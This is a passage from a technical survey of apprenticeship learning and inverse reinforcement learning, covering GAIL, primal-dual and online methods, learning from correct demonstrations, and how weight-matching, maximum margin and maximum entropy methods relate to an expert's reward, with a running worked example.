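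The gradient method still uses the basis rewards and either set of weights. It also returns a single stationary policy, so the designer doesn't have to convert a mixed policy. But the apprentice has to practise in the environment or a simulator.

### Replacing the weighted sum with a discriminator

Later in 2016, Ho and Ermon dropped the basis rewards too. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the apprentice's state-action pairs from the expert's. The apprentice receives more reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to separate the current policy's pairs from the expert's and taking a gradient step on the policy to make them harder to separate.

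Because GAIL aims to match the expert's whole occupancy measure, the designer doesn't have to list basis rewards, and an exact match rules out any loss from omitting one. But GAIL doesn't assume that more of anything is better. Suppose it starts from the running example's maximin policy, which takes C 90% of the time and B 10%. The best discriminator would attribute C to the apprentice with probability 0.57, B with probability 0.5 and D with probability 0, because only the expert takes D. GAIL would then give its highest reward to D, even though D earns nothing.

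GAIL worked well on difficult control problems, but its theory was less developed. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) noted that researchers had proved convergence to a globally optimal policy only for special cases with linear structure. Later methods simplified training. IQ-Learn, for example, represents the reward and the policy with a single value function, so it doesn't need a separate discriminator.

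### Keeping the basis with a primal-dual method

Kamoutsi and colleagues went back to LPAL and looked for a way to solve its linear program without listing the states. Their method keeps the positive weights. The idea is to turn the constraints into prices. In the notation used here, a number u(s) penalises any violation of the flow constraint in state s, and the weights wᵢ play the same part for the constraints on the leads. The program then becomes a game with the payoff

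Σ x(s, a) [ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) − u(s) ] + Σ α(s)u(s) − Σᵢ wᵢV̂ᵢ.

One player chooses the occupancies x to make the payoff large. The other chooses u and the weights w to make it small.

In the running example, the solution has weights (0.4, 0.6) and u = 6. The term in square brackets is then 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0 for B and C. It is −0.2 for A and −0.6 for D, so the first player has no reason to use either. The rest of the payoff is 6 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.4, which is the game value.

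The transition probabilities appear only in an average of u over next states. The apprentice can therefore replace this average with u at a single simulated next state, which is right on average, and improve x, u and w in many small, noisy steps. This requires a simulator that can start from any state and action, which is a stronger requirement than being able to practise in the environment. Kamoutsi and colleagues write x and u as weighted sums of a limited number of features to avoid storing a number for every state.

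After N steps and with m recordings, the apprentice falls short of the expert by at most order 1/√N + 1/√m, plus a term for how poorly the features represent the true x and u. The number of samples needed grows with the number of features but not with the number of states. Unlike the guarantee for the gradient method, this one concerns a nearly optimal policy. However, the term for the features doesn't shrink with more data, and a designer can rarely tell how large it is.

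### Learning while acting

All these methods evaluate only the final policy. *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, also counts the apprentice's losses while it learns, which would matter to the designer of a car that practises on real roads. It measures regret, which is how much worse the apprentice did than the expert in total over K episodes, under the reward function that makes this difference largest.

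Their algorithm updates both sides slightly after every episode. The new probability of each action is proportional to

π(a | s) exp(η Q(s, a)),

where π is the current policy, Q is the apprentice's estimate of the value of taking a in s and η sets the step size. This is the multiplicative update of MWAL, applied to actions instead of basis rewards. The reward moves a small step in the direction that favours the expert.

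The apprentice also adds a bonus to Q for actions it has rarely tried. Without this bonus, an apprentice that leaves the expert's usual path by chance might never learn how to return to it.

The regret over K episodes has one term that grows in proportion to √K and another that grows in proportion to K. The first term's contribution to the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√K. The second depends on the number of expert recordings and leaves a floor under the average loss that more episodes can't lower. The proof covers environments small enough to tabulate and allows every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so the result is about matching the expert, not beating it. A version with neural networks performed about as well as GAIL on continuous control tasks.

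### Faster rates from regularisation

Most of these methods have the same square-root rates as MWAL. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets faster rates by adding two penalties to the game between policy and reward, one for large rewards and one for policies far from a reference policy.

A calculation with a single weight w shows why a penalty on the reward helps. Let g be the expert's lead on one basis reward. Without a penalty, the opponent maximises gw, so it picks the largest or smallest allowed w depending on the sign of g, and a small error in g can switch it from one extreme to the other. With a penalty, it maximises

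gw − αw²/2,

and the best choice is w = g/α. If the estimate of g is off by e, the opponent's choice is off by e/α, but the objective is only e²/(2α) below its maximum. With N recordings, e is of order 1/√N, so this loss is of order 1/N.

Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound of order 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of recordings. They assume a finite number of steps per episode and limits on the complexity of the reward and value functions. The transitions can be unknown and the expert can act at random. Earlier methods of similar generality had error bounds of order 1/√K + 1/√N. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the new bound requires hundreds of episodes and recordings instead of tens of thousands.

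But the bound holds only for fixed penalties, and it applies to the game that includes them. A designer who cares about the ordinary difference in value has to make the penalties small. In the calculation above, keeping the penalty's effect on the objective to at most about ε requires α of order ε. The loss is then of order 1/(Nε), which falls below ε only when N is of order 1/ε², the old rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate, described earlier, has a similar limitation.

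### When asking the expert helps

So far the apprentice has only had recordings of the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study an apprentice that can also ask what the expert would do in states the apprentice itself has reached. They show that these queries help when the apprentice's model can't represent the expert's policy exactly. The traditional argument for queries is that they stop small errors from piling up, but Viano and colleagues note that more recent theory finds no such advantage when the model can represent the policy exactly.

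Let Q_E(s, a) be the expected reward from taking a in s and letting the expert continue. The difference in value between the expert and a policy π is then

V(π_E) − V(π) = Σₕ E[ Σₐ (π_E(a | s) − π(a | s)) Q_E(s, a) ],

where h runs over the steps of an episode and the expectation averages over the states that π visits at step h. To make this small, the apprentice has to know what the expert would do in the apprentice's own states. Recordings show only what it did in the expert's states.

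The OVI algorithm learns the policy one step at a time. Once the policy for the first h − 1 steps is fixed, the apprentice knows which states it will reach at step h. It queries the expert in those states and looks for action probabilities that do nearly as well as the expert's for every candidate Q_E. The only assumption about the apprentice's model is that one of the candidates is correct. This is a weaker requirement than being able to represent the expert's policy when, for example, the expert chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions.

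The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error ε takes sixteen times as many queries. Earlier value-based guarantees either covered only one-step problems or required the apprentice's model to represent the value function of every policy it might try. Viano and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this from recordings alone without further assumptions, because the number of recordings must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

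In tests on standard control tasks, the expert was a network of width 64 and the apprentice's network was often smaller. OVI outperformed a value-based method without queries, a method that uses queries to copy actions, and behaviour cloning. Its advantage was largest when the apprentice's network was much smaller than the expert's.

They also show that when the dynamics are unknown and episodes have several steps, knowing that the reward belongs to a small class isn't enough in general, even with queries. This limits how much a list of basis rewards can help. If the reward is a weighted sum of k basis rewards, Q_E is a sum of k basis value functions with the same weights, but computing those functions requires the dynamics and the expert's policy.

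### Apprenticeship as a concave objective

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) treats imitation as a case of concave-utility reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises a concave function F of its occupancy measure x. With an ordinary reward, F is linear. For imitation, F is −‖x − x_E‖², the negative squared distance between x and the expert's occupancy measure x_E.

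The agent can't turn F into one fixed reward, but it can use the slope of F at its current occupancy measure as a temporary reward. For imitation this is

2(x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)),

so the agent earns reward for doing what it does less often than the expert. The projection method uses the same rule for its weights. Lin and colleagues add a way of estimating x in large environments and a bonus for exploration.

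One analysis assumes that each transition probability is a simple function of known features of the current state and action and of the next state, with only a matrix of coefficients unknown. If the agent collects new trajectories for every policy update, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ of them. Reusing old trajectories reduces this to the order of 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on how flexible the policy is. Earlier guarantees applied only to state spaces small enough to list in a table, avoided the problem of exploration, or came without an efficient way to find the policy.

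The assumptions about F suit matching occupancy measures better than matching basis values. They require the temporary reward for a state-action pair to depend only on the occupancy of that pair, or at most a few others. The squared distance between basis values violates this requirement when a basis reward covers many pairs, because the temporary reward then depends on the occupancies of all of them. The theory also requires F to be smooth, but the maximin objective is concave and not smooth.

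### Learning to answer from correct demonstrations

Developers often train language models on questions paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as apprenticeship learning with a single step. The question is the state, the whole answer is one action, and an unknown reward function determines which answers are correct. A question may have millions of correct answers, but the apprentice has to produce only one.

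The usual training method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable. It works well if the expert's policy belongs to a small, known class. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward function belongs to a known finite class and let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. When the expert is always correct, this is a weaker assumption, because any class of policies can be converted into a class of rewards that is no larger, by giving each policy a reward that counts every answer the policy might give as correct.

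Under this assumption, maximum likelihood can fail even with two candidate reward functions. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1. Only 0 is correct under the first candidate, and both are correct under the second. If the first candidate is the true reward function, every recorded answer is 0, which is also consistent with the second. A policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every new one then has the highest possible likelihood, but it is nearly always wrong if nearly all test questions are new.

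Maximum likelihood can still fail if we exclude such odd policies and consider only two, each of which picks uniformly from the answers that one candidate reward function accepts. Suppose one question has 20 possible answers. The true reward function accepts 11 of them and the other candidate accepts 10. The two sets share a single answer, which the expert always gives. This answer has probability 1/11 under the first policy and 1/10 under the second, so maximum likelihood picks the second, which is right only 10% of the time. More recordings of the expert strengthen this preference.

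Joshi and colleagues' algorithm resembles MWAL, with every candidate reward function as a basis reward. The true weights put everything on one candidate. For always-correct experts, it works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer that has the largest total weight of candidates accepting it.
3. Look at the expert's answer. Set the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
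4. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the apprentice's.

The apprentice never finds out whether its own answer was correct. Even so, it makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidates:

1. The apprentice's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the expert's. Ignoring candidates that accept both, the weight accepting only the apprentice's answer is therefore at least the weight accepting only the expert's.
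2. The update removes the first of these weights and doubles the second, so the total weight never grows. It starts at |R|.
3. The true reward function accepts every expert answer, so its weight never falls to zero. It doubles whenever the apprentice makes a mistake.
4. After M mistakes this weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed |R|. Hence M is at most log₂ |R|.

In both examples above, the algorithm makes no mistakes, because the shared answer always has the most weight behind it.

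A softer version of the update handles rewards between 0 and 1 and experts who make errors. For an optimal expert, m demonstrations bring the expected loss on a new question down to at most

(16 ln |R| + 12 ln(2/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 2,650 demonstrations are enough for a loss of 0.1. With a trillion candidates, about 4,900 are. The number of possible answers doesn't matter.

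Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's proof can be adapted to this setting, where it would give an error of order √(ln |R| / m). Their own error bound is better when the expert is nearly optimal and has the same order otherwise. Their algorithm also goes through the data only once, while MWAL re-estimates the value of its policy under every candidate reward in each round. If the apprentice may offer several answers and needs only one to be correct, the bound on mistakes is smaller, and with three answers per question it is halved.

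This approach works without copying the expert. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, the apprentice can perform perfectly without data. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let it reproduce how often the expert gives each answer.

None of these methods is yet practical for training a language model. If the reward function is a network with N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂ |R| can be as large as 32N. For a billion parameters and a loss of 0.1, the formula gives about 3.5 trillion demonstrations. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every possible setting of the parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate the algorithm and which class of rewards to use, since a developer starts with a pretrained policy, not a set of candidate rewards. OVI avoids the computational problem by choosing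 one word fragment at a time instead of searching over whole answers, but it needs an expert that can respond to the apprentice's unfinished answers during training.

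## What the weights say about the expert's reward

An apprentice can do as well as the expert without learning the expert's reward. A designer may still want that reward to explain the expert's behaviour or to plan in an environment where nobody has recorded the expert. Recordings of the expert usually aren't enough to determine the reward, because many different weights fit the same behaviour.

### When a reward fits a policy

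In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Their condition covers rewards that depend only on the state. Let R and V be lists of the reward and the expert's value in each state. The matrix P_E contains the transition probabilities when the agent takes the expert's action in each state, and P_a contains them when it takes action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the usual test of optimality, that no single change of action helps. The argument has three steps:

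1. The expert's value is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γP_E V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state leads to at least as much future value as any other action, so P_E V ≥ P_a V. The current reward drops out because it is the same for every action.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

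(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Requiring the expert's policy to be optimal gives one linear inequality on the reward for each state and each alternative action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these inequalities, and so does any other constant reward. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum.

When the reward also depends on the action and is a weighted sum of basis rewards, the condition becomes

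Σᵢ wᵢ[Vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s, a)] ≥ 0 for every s and a,

where Vᵢ(s) is the expert's i-th basis value from state s, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the same value if the agent takes a once and then follows the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) uses a similar condition for sums of basis functions, but with a strict inequality, which rules out the zero reward.

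Suppose that the expert in the running example always takes C, so that its basis values are (6, 6). Taking A once and then returning to C gives (6.4, 5.4), and taking B once gives (5.4, 6.4). The inequalities for A and B are therefore

−0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂ ≥ 0 and 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ ≥ 0.

If the weights are positive and sum to one, w₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. More recordings of this expert would only show C again. Villin (2024) makes the general point that reward estimates remain non-unique even with endless demonstrations.

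The original expert at (4, 5) is optimal only if both weights are zero. It uses B, C and D, so all three would have to earn the same reward. D always earns 0, so B and C would have to earn 0 too.

A reward outside the basis can easily fit this expert. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward, using one that penalises only the actions the policy never takes. Here, that reward is −1 for A and 0 for the rest. The expert is optimal under it, but so is "always D", so it doesn't explain why the expert prefers C. Restricting the reward to a basis at least lets the designer discover that the expert or the basis is imperfect.

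### Reusing the weights in a new setting

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 does no harm while the apprentice stays in the original environment, since C is optimal for every weight in that range. But suppose the apprentice must then choose between two roads in a new town. The fast road has basis values (10, 0) and the quiet road has (0, 9.5).

| Weights | Value of the fast road | Value of the quiet road |
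| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 4 | 5.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 4.75 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 6 | 3.8 |

The apprentice chooses different roads at the two ends of the range, and its choice changes at a first weight of about 0.487. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) but the apprentice plans with (0.4, 0.6), it picks the quiet road and loses 2.2 out of 6.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) separates harmless ambiguity from the kind that causes such mistakes. Rescaling the reward is harmless, and so is potential shaping, which assigns a number to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to the reward at each step. The added terms cancel along the way, so their total depends only on the starting state. Other differences between rewards change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the expert never visited.

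### What the matching weights measure

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the weights point from the feature expectations of the current mix of policies to those of the expert. They therefore show where the mix still falls short of the expert, not what the expert's reward is.

When the expert always takes C, the projection method starts from "always D", uses weights proportional to (1, 1), finds C and stops. It would do the same for any true expert weights from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4). Planning with equal weights in the new town leads to the fast road, but an expert with weights (0.45, 0.55) would prefer the quiet road. To that expert, the quiet road is worth 5.2 and the fast road 4.5.

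Abbeel and Ng printed some of the weights behind the policies they selected in the driving experiment.

| Style | Collision | Off the road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
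| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

Most of these weights look sensible, though the theory doesn't guarantee it. In the nice style, the lane weights follow the order the driver intended, from highest to lowest: right, middle, left, then both verges.

Some entries fit less well. The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, but the weight on collisions is slightly positive. The same driver spent no time in either outer lane, yet the right lane has nearly twice the penalty of the left. The "right lane nasty" driver preferred the verge, but the weight on the right lane is slightly higher. (The nine distance weights missing from the table may explain that one.)

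The five lane weights in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, as expected if they measure a difference between two drivers. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so any extra time the expert spends in one must come from the others. The heavier penalty on the right lane is then probably there because the earlier policies spent more time in that lane than in the left one, so it is weak evidence of the driver's preferences.

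For the same reason, only the differences between the lane weights matter, and the sign of a single weight has no meaning. Adding 1 to all five would raise the value of every policy equally, so it would change no decision.

### Telling human from machine

Christiano describes the loop as a contest in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He calls the human expert Hugh, the reinforcement learner Arthur and the support vector machine Eva. In each round, Eva learns a classifier that separates Hugh from all of Arthur's policies so far, and Arthur looks for a policy that the classifier labels as Hugh. On this reading, Abbeel and Ng's reward function is a test for being human. Christiano accepts both descriptions because he expects the classifier to converge towards a reward for "successful human-like performance", or at least a sufficient criterion for it.

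The difference matters when the human can do something that the program can't. In the video game described earlier, where only the human can collect a star, Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human.

Suppose, for example, that the human scores 10 points and collects one star. The program can score 10 points without a star, or it can try for stars, which gives it 2 points and 0.1 stars on average. Once it has found the first policy, it differs from the human only in stars, so all the weight goes to stars and the next policy scores 2 points. The mix of policies nearest to the human would use this second policy less than 0.2% of the time, but a designer who runs only the last policy gets a program that plays far worse than it could.

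Christiano's remedy is to change the demonstration. The human inspects Eva's classifier, either by reading its weights if it is linear or by playing and seeing which behavior reveals that the player is human. The human then tries to score as well as possible while looking like a machine. Here the human only needs to stop collecting stars, and then Eva trains again. Because the contest is a zero-sum game, the order of moves doesn't matter in principle, so the human can wait for Eva's classifier and respond to it instead of guessing what it will be.

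He admits that the general problem is much harder. A person may be unable to move through a game the way a program does. He suggests giving the person a program-controlled character that obeys instructions such as "move to point X", or using an optimiser to find a path close to the human's that still fools Eva. He doesn't test these ideas in the post. The remedy also has a drawback if stars are actually worth something, since the human gives up that value in the demonstrations.

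Christiano says that Abbeel and Ng's framework will never perform better than the expert and will copy every quirk that a linear classifier can measure. Abbeel and Ng claimed performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. Both statements can be right, because Christiano's applies to the matching mix and Abbeel and Ng's can apply to a single policy on the list, such as "always C" in the running example.

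Christiano argues that an apprentice could far outperform an unaided person by imitating experts who use AI systems while they demonstrate. Many AI safety researchers had dismissed imitation because it seemed unable to go beyond human level. Christiano leaves open whether this approach would make full use of an AI's abilities. He thinks the more serious problem is that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the goal by other means. The star is an example, since the program could have scored as many points as the human without being able to play like one.

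### Maximum margin planning

Some methods do try to find weights that work elsewhere. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to learn from paths on some maps and then plan on new ones. They look for the shortest weight vector under which the expert beats every alternative by a margin:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π.

The loss L(π) measures how far π departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the expert didn't. The expert must therefore score much higher than a very different policy, but may score only slightly higher than a similar one. Zero weights fail because they give every policy the same score. If no weights satisfy every inequality, the method allows violations but penalizes them.

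The algorithm repeats two steps. First, it finds the best policy for the current reward plus the loss, where the loss makes wrong choices artificially attractive. Then it shrinks the weights slightly and moves them towards the expert's basis values and away from that policy's.

In the running example, take the expert who always chooses C, and charge a loss of 1 for each step on which the apprentice takes another action. The conditions for A and B are

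0.6(w₁ + w₂) ≥ w₁ + 1 and 0.6(w₁ + w₂) ≥ w₂ + 1.

The shortest weights that satisfy the constraints are (5, 5), or (0.5, 0.5) after rescaling, and with them the apprentice takes the fast road in the new town. If the designer decides that taking A is twice as bad a mistake as taking B, the weights become (7, 8), or about (0.47, 0.53), and the apprentice takes the quiet road. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the change of road comes from the designer's choice of loss function.

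Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on held-out regions of a map, using colours from satellite images as the basis. The robot planned along roads in the new region when the single example path followed a road, and among trees when the example stayed hidden there. In another test, which used laser data from a helicopter, the learned paths avoided buildings and grass and often matched the teacher's.

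Two alternatives did worse in the laser test. A classifier that predicted the next move was typically right 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors accumulated and produced poor paths. A trainer who knew the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced also labelled areas by hand as low, medium or high cost. The resulting costs looked right but led to significantly worse plans, so inspecting a learned reward is not enough to tell how well a planner will perform with it.

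These tests show that the weights can carry over to similar terrain, but not that they are the expert's own. Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether a true reward exists. It does assume that some weights make the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption often fails when the expert is imperfect or the basis rewards leave something out.

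### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues assume instead that the expert makes mistakes, and that larger mistakes are rarer. Many distributions over paths match the expert's basis values. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random, on the principle that a model shouldn't express preferences that the data don't require. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path τ is then proportional to

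exp(w·f(τ)),

where f(τ) contains the path's basis totals. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times (about 2.7 times) as likely.

The weights that maximise the probability of the recordings are also the weights for which the model matches the expert's basis values. The gradient is

μ_E − μ(w),

the expert's basis values minus the model's. The projection method uses the same kind of gap as its weights, so its weights shrink to nothing as the match improves. Here the gap is only the next change to the weights, which add up all the changes and settle at a definite value.

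Computing μ(w) takes two passes through the environment. The backward pass sums the exponentiated reward of the paths that follow each action, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass uses those probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.

In the running example, the version with discounting makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With both weights at zero, the four actions are equally likely and the basis values are (4, 4). The gap from the expert's (4, 5) is (0, 1), so the first step raises only the second weight. The weights converge to about (0.33, 0.70). The model then takes A 22% of the time, B 32%, C 30% and D 16%, which reproduces the expert's (4, 5).

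There is now a unique set of weights for an expert who was not optimal under any non-zero weights. But these weights depend on the assumption about mistakes, which is wrong here because the real expert never takes A and takes C two-thirds of the time.

Planning with these weights is also unsafe. B earns 0.70 per step under them and C earns 0.62, so the optimal policy always chooses B. If the true weights are (0.9, 0.1), that policy is worth 1, while the expert's is worth 4.1. An apprentice that acts as randomly as the model still matches the expert, so the performance guarantee applies to that random policy but not to the optimal one.

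A different problem arises if the expert never makes mistakes and always takes C, because the fit then keeps improving as the weights grow. Weights of 20 each make C 96% likely, but no finite weights make it certain. If fitting starts with both weights at zero, they grow equally, so the apprentice would again choose the fast road, but only because the example is symmetrical.

Gleave and Toyer explain the weights as Lagrange multipliers for the constraints that the apprentice's basis values match the expert's. Each weight measures how much the optimum would change if its constraint changed slightly. They also recommend causal entropy for environments with random outcomes, because it counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, whereas ordinary entropy also counts the environment's. Suppose two actions earn the same reward, but one has a certain outcome and the other leads to either of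 two states with equal probability. Maximising ordinary entropy gives the uncertain action a probability of 2/3, as if the expert liked risk, while maximising causal entropy gives each action a probability of 1/2.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route with 22 basis totals based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

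| Method | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-by-action model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the action-by-action model, a turn is more likely when the best route beyond it is better. This model has a bias that maximum entropy avoids. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share the first turn, the action-by-action model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%, while maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third.

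The improvements were statistically significant, but the lead over the action-by-action model was small. The test is a fair check of whether one set of weights works for many destinations, though it covers only one city and one group of drivers. It can't show whether the weights are right, because the drivers never stated their own.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, identified the kind of expert that the maximum entropy method assumes. Their expert can choose the probabilities of the next state directly, but is penalised for moving them away from what they would be without control. In this model, the expert's behaviour determines the cost function uniquely. For example, if two next states would be equally likely without control and the expert reaches one four times as often as the other, their values must differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.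 Maximum entropy is the special case in which all possible next states are equally likely without control.

Dvijotham and Todorov compared methods on a gridworld with an ordinary optimal expert, giving each method the exact frequencies with which the expert visited the states. Their method inferred values very similar to the true ones, although the expert didn't fit its assumptions. They offer no guarantee that the agreement would be as close elsewhere. The cost function from Ng and Russell's method gave values quite different from the true ones. The matching method and the linear program of Syed and colleagues recovered the policy, which is all they are designed to do.

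### Keeping every reward that fits

An apprentice can keep the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set, instead of breaking the tie. For the expert who always takes C, this set is the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe the set in general, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses them to find how far a reward can change before a policy stops being optimal.

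The inequalities require an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far its policy's value may fall below the best possible value. The apprentice keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit.

In the running example, suppose the expert at (4, 5) may fall short of optimal by up to 2. If the weights are positive and sum to one, the first weight must then be between 0.33 and 0.64, which doesn't settle which road is better. Suppose a second demonstrator takes A half the time and C the other half, for basis values of (8, 3), and may fall short by up to 0.5. This demonstrator's behavior limits the first weight to between 0.5 and 0.7. Together, the two demonstrators narrow it to between 0.5 and 0.64, where the fast road is always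 better, and this result doesn't require either of them to be optimal.

The limits on how far each expert falls short must be correct. If the designer had declared that the first expert falls short by less than the game value of 1.4, no positive weights would fit. That empty set would reveal the error, but a limit that is only slightly too strict can exclude the true weights and leave others, with no warning.

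Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set never grows as demonstrators are added. They also prove that it must shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on state-action pairs that nobody has yet demonstrated and its declared limit is below α divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 100 pairs covered and α = 0.2, the limit must be below 0.002. Their rewards sum to one over all state-action pairs, so typical rewards are tiny as well, which makes this limit less strict than it sounds.

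They also bound how badly the true optimal policy could do under any reward left in the set. The first bound is small if some mix of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second is small if there are enough varied demonstrators to rule out each seriously wrong reward, even if none of them is close to optimal. They construct cases in which the errors of maximum entropy and a method based on ranking the demonstrators stay fixed while the first bound becomes arbitrarily small. Their experiments on a gridworld and on fine-tuning a language model were consistent with the theory.

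A constant reward still meets all of these conditions, because every policy is optimal under it. Requiring positive weights that sum to one excludes the zero reward but not necessarily other constant rewards. In a gridworld with one basis reward per region, for example, equal weights give the same reward everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore still need further rules to break ties and select a useful reward from the set.

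### Checking a learned reward

Held-out recordings from the same environment test the fit but may not distinguish between different weights. Any first weight between 0.4 and 0.6 predicts that the expert will take C, so all weights in that range score perfectly. The taxi and map tests are more informative because each new destination or region creates a different planning problem.

The most direct test is to watch the expert in a second environment where the remaining candidate weights lead to different choices. If an optimal expert takes the fast road in the new town, the first weight is at least 0.487, which narrows its range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.487–0.6. A designer who can choose the options can halve the range with each choice the expert makes, so four choices reduce its width from 0.2 to 0.0125. This is why Larian and colleagues, in the work on teaching described earlier, let the teacher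 choose the environments.

If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, the inferred range could exclude the true weights. Allowing for a shortfall of up to 1 in the new town makes this less likely but widens the range. Taking the fast road then shows only that the first weight is at least 0.436, which is not enough to determine which road to choose.

A designer can also ask which of the two roads is better. Gleave and Toyer note that such comparisons avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but demand more thought from the person. The designer doesn't have to name any weights, and can ask only when the remaining weights lead to different plans.
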